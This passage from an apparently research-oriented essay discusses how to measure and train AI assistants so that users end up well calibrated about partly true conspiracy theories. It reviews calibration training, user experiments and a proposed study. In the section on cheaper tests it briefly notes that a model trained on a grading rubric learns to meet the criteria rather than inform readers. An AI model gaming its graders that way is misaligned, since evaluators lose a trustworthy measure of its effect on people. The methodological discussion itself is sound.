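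In the 2024 survey of scientists and other experts on the origin of COVID-19, the average probability of a research accident was 21%. If a user starts at 60%, a measured answer that brings them to 25% cuts their squared distance to that average from 0.152 to 0.002, while a flat debunking that takes them to 2% cuts it only to 0.036. Judged only by how far belief falls, the flat debunking would look better by 23 points.

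This result depends on the reference figure. If the right figure were 50%, the user would have been better off at 60% than after either answer. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis across the range of the panel's estimates and report whether the ranking of the answers changes. They should also choose the panel with some care, because a panel of the scientists who condemned laboratory theories in *The Lancet* in February 2020 would have rewarded assistants for being overconfident. It would help if members read the same evidence and wrote down their estimates before discussing them, without consulting the model under test. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposed protocol for studying what people retain from AI fact-checking, asks researchers to document the basis for every reference judgment and any disagreements about it.

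Researchers don't need a panel if they ask questions that will resolve later. For example, they could ask users for the probability that Cloudflare's chart will show bots making more than 60% of requests for web pages in the first week of June 2027, then check the result. This works well for quantities but badly for secrets, because a question like "Will anyone publish proof of the plot by the end of 2027?" will almost certainly resolve to no, even if the plot is real.

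Researchers can also invent cases so that they know the correct answers. They might make up a town, a bus company and a rumour that the company sabotaged a rival, then write a file of invoices, emails and news reports. They decide which parts of the rumour are true, including the motive, which outsiders can rarely establish in real life. Invented cases test how well an answer conveys evidence, but they reveal little about how it affects people with firmly held beliefs, because participants have never heard the rumour before.

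A good study would use all of these methods. Each fails for a different reason, so an answer that does better against the panel, on the resolved questions and in the planted cases is probably better.

### Training models on what readers conclude

Developers can also train a model directly on its readers' forecasts. The closest work to this is *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), which calls a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then make calibrated predictions about related questions. By this definition, calibration depends on the probabilities that readers take away from the text, not on how many hedges it contains.

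Band and colleagues turned trivia questions into requests for paragraphs on the same subjects. In the first stage of training, Llama 2 7B wrote many paragraphs for each request, and a second model merged them into one that expressed confidence in each claim according to how often it appeared. If 90% of the drafts gave one answer and 5% gave another, the merged paragraph would include both answers with those levels of confidence, in words or numbers. They then trained Llama to write paragraphs like the merged ones.

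The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model wrote a paragraph, a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question, and the model's reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. A confident but wrong paragraph leads the reader to give the right answer a very low probability, which makes the reward very low. The model does best by leaving the reader with probabilities that match the truth.

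The resulting model was much better calibrated than versions trained only to be factual, and about as accurate or better. On the trivia questions, this held with both human and simulated readers. With simulated readers, it also held for science questions and for biographies, which the model had not been trained on.

A developer could adapt this to partly true theories by asking the reader about each claim. For the four claims in the table, the average logarithmic reward is −0.71 for a reader who stays at 0.6 throughout, −0.92 after flat debunking, −1.20 after uncritical agreement and −0.11 after separate judgments. Training would therefore push the model away from both debunking and uncritical agreement. The developer wouldn't need a rule telling the model to break theories into claims, because a reader can't score well on all four without learning to tell them apart.

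Testing on trivia differs from answering questions about partly true theories in two major ways. First, trivia questions have known answers, while training on disputed claims would rely on reference probabilities and inherit any errors in them. Second, Band and colleagues told their human and simulated readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer. That was reasonable for their purpose, but someone who has believed in a government plot for years won't set the belief aside on request. They define calibration relative to a particular reader, so one answer could be well calibrated for a newcomer and poorly calibrated for a believer who discounts half of it.

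### Are people more accurate after talking to an assistant?

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 have measured accuracy instead of just belief change. They give a mixed picture.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), the estimated chance that a participant answered correctly rose from 56% to 69% after they talked to a language model. Participants still did worse than the model alone, which means they sometimes rejected good advice. Participants who received arguments also had a worse Brier score (0.376) than those who did not (0.329), so adding arguments doesn't necessarily give people a better sense of how sure to be.

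*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared a debate between AI models with advice from a single AI consultant. After the debates, the Brier score of the people judging the claims improved from 0.272 to 0.231. After the consultations, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, and the judges were especially overconfident when they felt surest. A judge who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. The advantage of debate over consultancy was more than three times as large for people with mainstream beliefs as for people with sceptical ones, which is a good reason to test answers on both groups.

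Some studies measure whether people come to agree with the assistant, rather than whether they become better calibrated. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants switched to the AI's side in 21% of cases, and in the fact-checking task their beliefs moved towards the extremes of the scale. Whether these shifts are good depends on whether the AI was right.

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), a study of a fact-checking assistant, comes closest to testing partly true theories. It had 961 participants and included some claims of mixed truth. One group explored evidence with the assistant, another read its verdict with sources, a third searched the web unaided, and a control group read unrelated news. About ten days later, the researchers tested people again without the assistant.

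| Group | Correct straight after the task | Correct on the same claims ten days later | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored evidence with the assistant | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Read the assistant's verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Searched unaided | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

Most of the assistant's benefit disappeared within ten days, and none of it carried over to claims people hadn't seen. In the debunking experiments, by contrast, people's belief in their own theories stayed lower for two months. Perhaps a tailored argument about something a person cares about has a more lasting effect than a verdict on a claim from a list.

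The very good figure for unaided searching is somewhat suspect. Churina and colleagues recruited that group later instead of randomising it with the others, and only 46% of its members came back, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. The people who returned to judge five unfamiliar claims without help may well have been the ones who were good at it.

For partly true theories, the main limitation is the scoring. Participants had to choose "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence", and an answer about a mixed claim counted as correct if it matched the label most fact-checkers chose. Someone who knew which half was true would get no credit unless they picked that label. None of the experiments described here measured people's credence in the true and false parts of one theory before and after an assistant's answer, so they don't show which of the three views leaves people best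 calibrated.

### A study that could compare the answers

A university research group could easily run such a study with six real theories and two invented ones. Each theory would have about six claims: two documented, two strongly contradicted by the evidence, one unresolved, and one that supposedly links the facts to the conspiracy. One theory should be mostly true and another almost wholly false, because otherwise an assistant could do well by telling everyone that every theory is partly true. A believer and a sceptic should both approve the wording of each theory's claims before the experiment starts.

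The researchers would recruit believers, sceptics and people who are unsure, and randomly assign the members of each camp to one of four groups.

| Group | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Firm correction | Says the theory is wrong and argues against its unsupported claims, granting documented ones when the user relies on them |
| Verdict left to the user | Sets out the evidence and the main interpretations, with how well the evidence supports each, and gives no verdict |
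| Separate judgments | Judges each claim and the link between them, then the whole theory |
| Control | Discusses something unrelated |

The first three groups should get the same model, the same file of facts and answers of similar length, since people tend to trust longer explanations regardless of their content. Flat debunking and uncritical agreement are also useful comparisons, but they deliberately mislead people. The researchers could use them only with the invented theories, where a false belief does no harm once someone has explained the experiment to the participants afterward.

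**The conversation** should last at least five exchanges, and participants should be free to ask what they like. Testing single answers would miss the drift that sets in when a user asks one leading question after another. To make sure each conversation includes a leading question, the researchers could require one, such as whether governments have ever run fake accounts.

Letting people converse freely makes the results harder to interpret, because no two people will have the same conversation. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll whom researchers assign to the same uncivil chatbot. Their conversations will differ greatly, partly because of traits that also affect their opinions. Random assignment therefore shows the effect of being given a certain kind of assistant, but it can't show that a particular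 sentence caused that effect. A smaller side experiment with fixed text could test individual sentences. That seems worthwhile, since *Just the facts* found that a single tailored message also reduced belief.

Before and after the conversation, participants would give a probability for every claim and for the theory as a whole, which would allow comparison with older studies. Dollman found that ratings from visitors to the DebunkBot site clustered at 0, 50 and 100. The slider started at 50, so anyone who clicked straight through appeared undecided. Trattner warns that dividing ratings by 100 doesn't turn a slider running from "guessing" to "certain" into a probability scale. To give usable probabilities, participants need a few practice questions, an explanation of the scoring and a slider with no starting position.

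Asking people to rate six claims separately also teaches them to consider the theory claim by claim. Even the control group might improve, and the questionnaire would partly make up for answers that don't separate the claims. The researchers could check for this effect by having a random half of the participants skip the first set of ratings, then comparing the two halves on the second set alone.

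In a follow-up three weeks later, everyone would rate the same claims again. They would then rate the claims of a theory they had never heard of, using a file of documents and no assistant. An invented theory is best because the researchers know every answer. This second task would show whether people had learned anything about weighing a theory or had only absorbed a verdict. Trattner recommends comparing such groups with people who practised on their own as well as with people who did nothing. The *Althea* results suggest adding a properly randomised group of people who search without an assistant.

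Many people won't return, so if researchers want 400 in each of the four groups and 70% come back, they need to recruit nearly 2,300. Those who return may also differ from those who don't. After the Kirk experiment, Costello, Rabb and colleagues found some evidence that whether people returned was related to the conversation they had been given and what they believed after it. Researchers should decide how to handle this before they see the results.

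Asking people whether they liked or trusted the assistant would be a misleading way to measure quality. When Costello and colleagues had an unrestricted GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories, participants thought it made stronger arguments and was more collaborative than the version that argued against the theories. Their trust in AI also rose more.

People also don't seem to work out for themselves which assistants deserve trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or somewhere in between. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. People who ask about a secret plot almost never get that feedback, and without it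 the AI that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

In a better test of trust, people would first make their own ratings, and the assistant would then give them some correct and some incorrect advice about the new theory. Well-placed trust means accepting more of the correct advice than the incorrect. An answer that raises acceptance of both equally has only made people more compliant.

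The main outcome would be the Brier score three weeks later, with calibration and discrimination reported separately for believers and sceptics. If firm correction lowered credence in the documented claims as well as the false ones, that would confirm the main worry about it. If credence in the documented claims held steady, the worry would look overblown, and firm correction would have the advantage of being shorter. The researchers should decide in advance what difference is too small to matter because, as Trattner notes, failing to find a significant difference between two answers doesn't show that they work equally well.

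### Where cheaper tests go wrong

A study like that takes months, and developers change their models faster than that. They will want something they can run overnight.

One option is to have a person or another model grade answers against a rubric, checking whether each answer confirms the documented claims, rejects the unsupported ones, explains why the link between them fails and offers a rival explanation. This is quick and catches the crudest failures, such as calling the bot figures baseless. But a rubric doesn't measure how the answer affects the reader. An answer can meet every criterion and still mislead through its order and emphasis, or bury the one sentence the user needed among others that satisfy the grader. If developers then train on the rubric, the model will learn to meet the criteria, probably with longer answers.

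The rubric's author also decides in advance which claims are true, so an accurate answer can lose marks when it contradicts the rubric, which was the risk with the chatbot audit's Kennedy question. A grader model may share the mistakes of the model it grades, especially if both learned from the same wrong headlines about bots overtaking humans for the first time. None of the studies described here compared rubric scores with what readers came to believe, so we can't assume that higher scores mean more accurate beliefs. Developers can at least test the grader by including answers they know to be misleading, such as a list of true but sinister-sounding facts with no verdict, and checking whether it marks them down.

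The other option is to replace the readers with simulated ones, but in one direct comparison the simulation showed a much larger effect than the experiment with real people. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, wrote a briefing on the persuasion tactics common in false claims, with a reminder that using such a tactic doesn't make a claim false. They first tested it with GPT-4o-mini, simulating US adults whose profiles came from real survey answers. On a seven-point scale, the briefing widened the gap between the ratings of true and false claims by 1.29 points. They then tested the same briefing on real American adults, in an experiment with 749 people, and the gap widened by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant.

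Besides getting the size wrong, the simulation showed adults coming to believe true claims more, with their average rating rising from 4.03 to 4.69. Real people's belief in true claims hardly differed between those who got the briefing and those who didn't. When Guo and colleagues left out the reminder, the briefing made GPT-4o-mini better at telling true claims from false ones and made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse, so a developer who tested only one of these models could have drawn either conclusion.

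The simulation did correctly suggest that the briefing would help most with unfamiliar claims, where real people's gap did widen, by 0.42 points. In the work of Band and colleagues, simulated readers agreed closely with human ones, probably because the task was different. Their readers had to work out what a paragraph implied about a trivia question while ignoring everything else they knew, which is mostly a matter of reading, and a model can do that. Predicting whether a person who distrusts the government will believe the paragraph takes more than reading, and a model playing such a person may be far too easily persuaded by a good argument.

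Simulated readers are therefore best used to check what an answer conveys. A developer could show one the answer about the dead internet theory, ask how likely each claim seems based on that answer, and rewrite the answer if the estimate for the government plot is 30%. Rubrics can reject the worst drafts before that step. To choose between two answers that pass both checks, the developer still needs to question real believers and sceptics, and to question them again a few weeks later.
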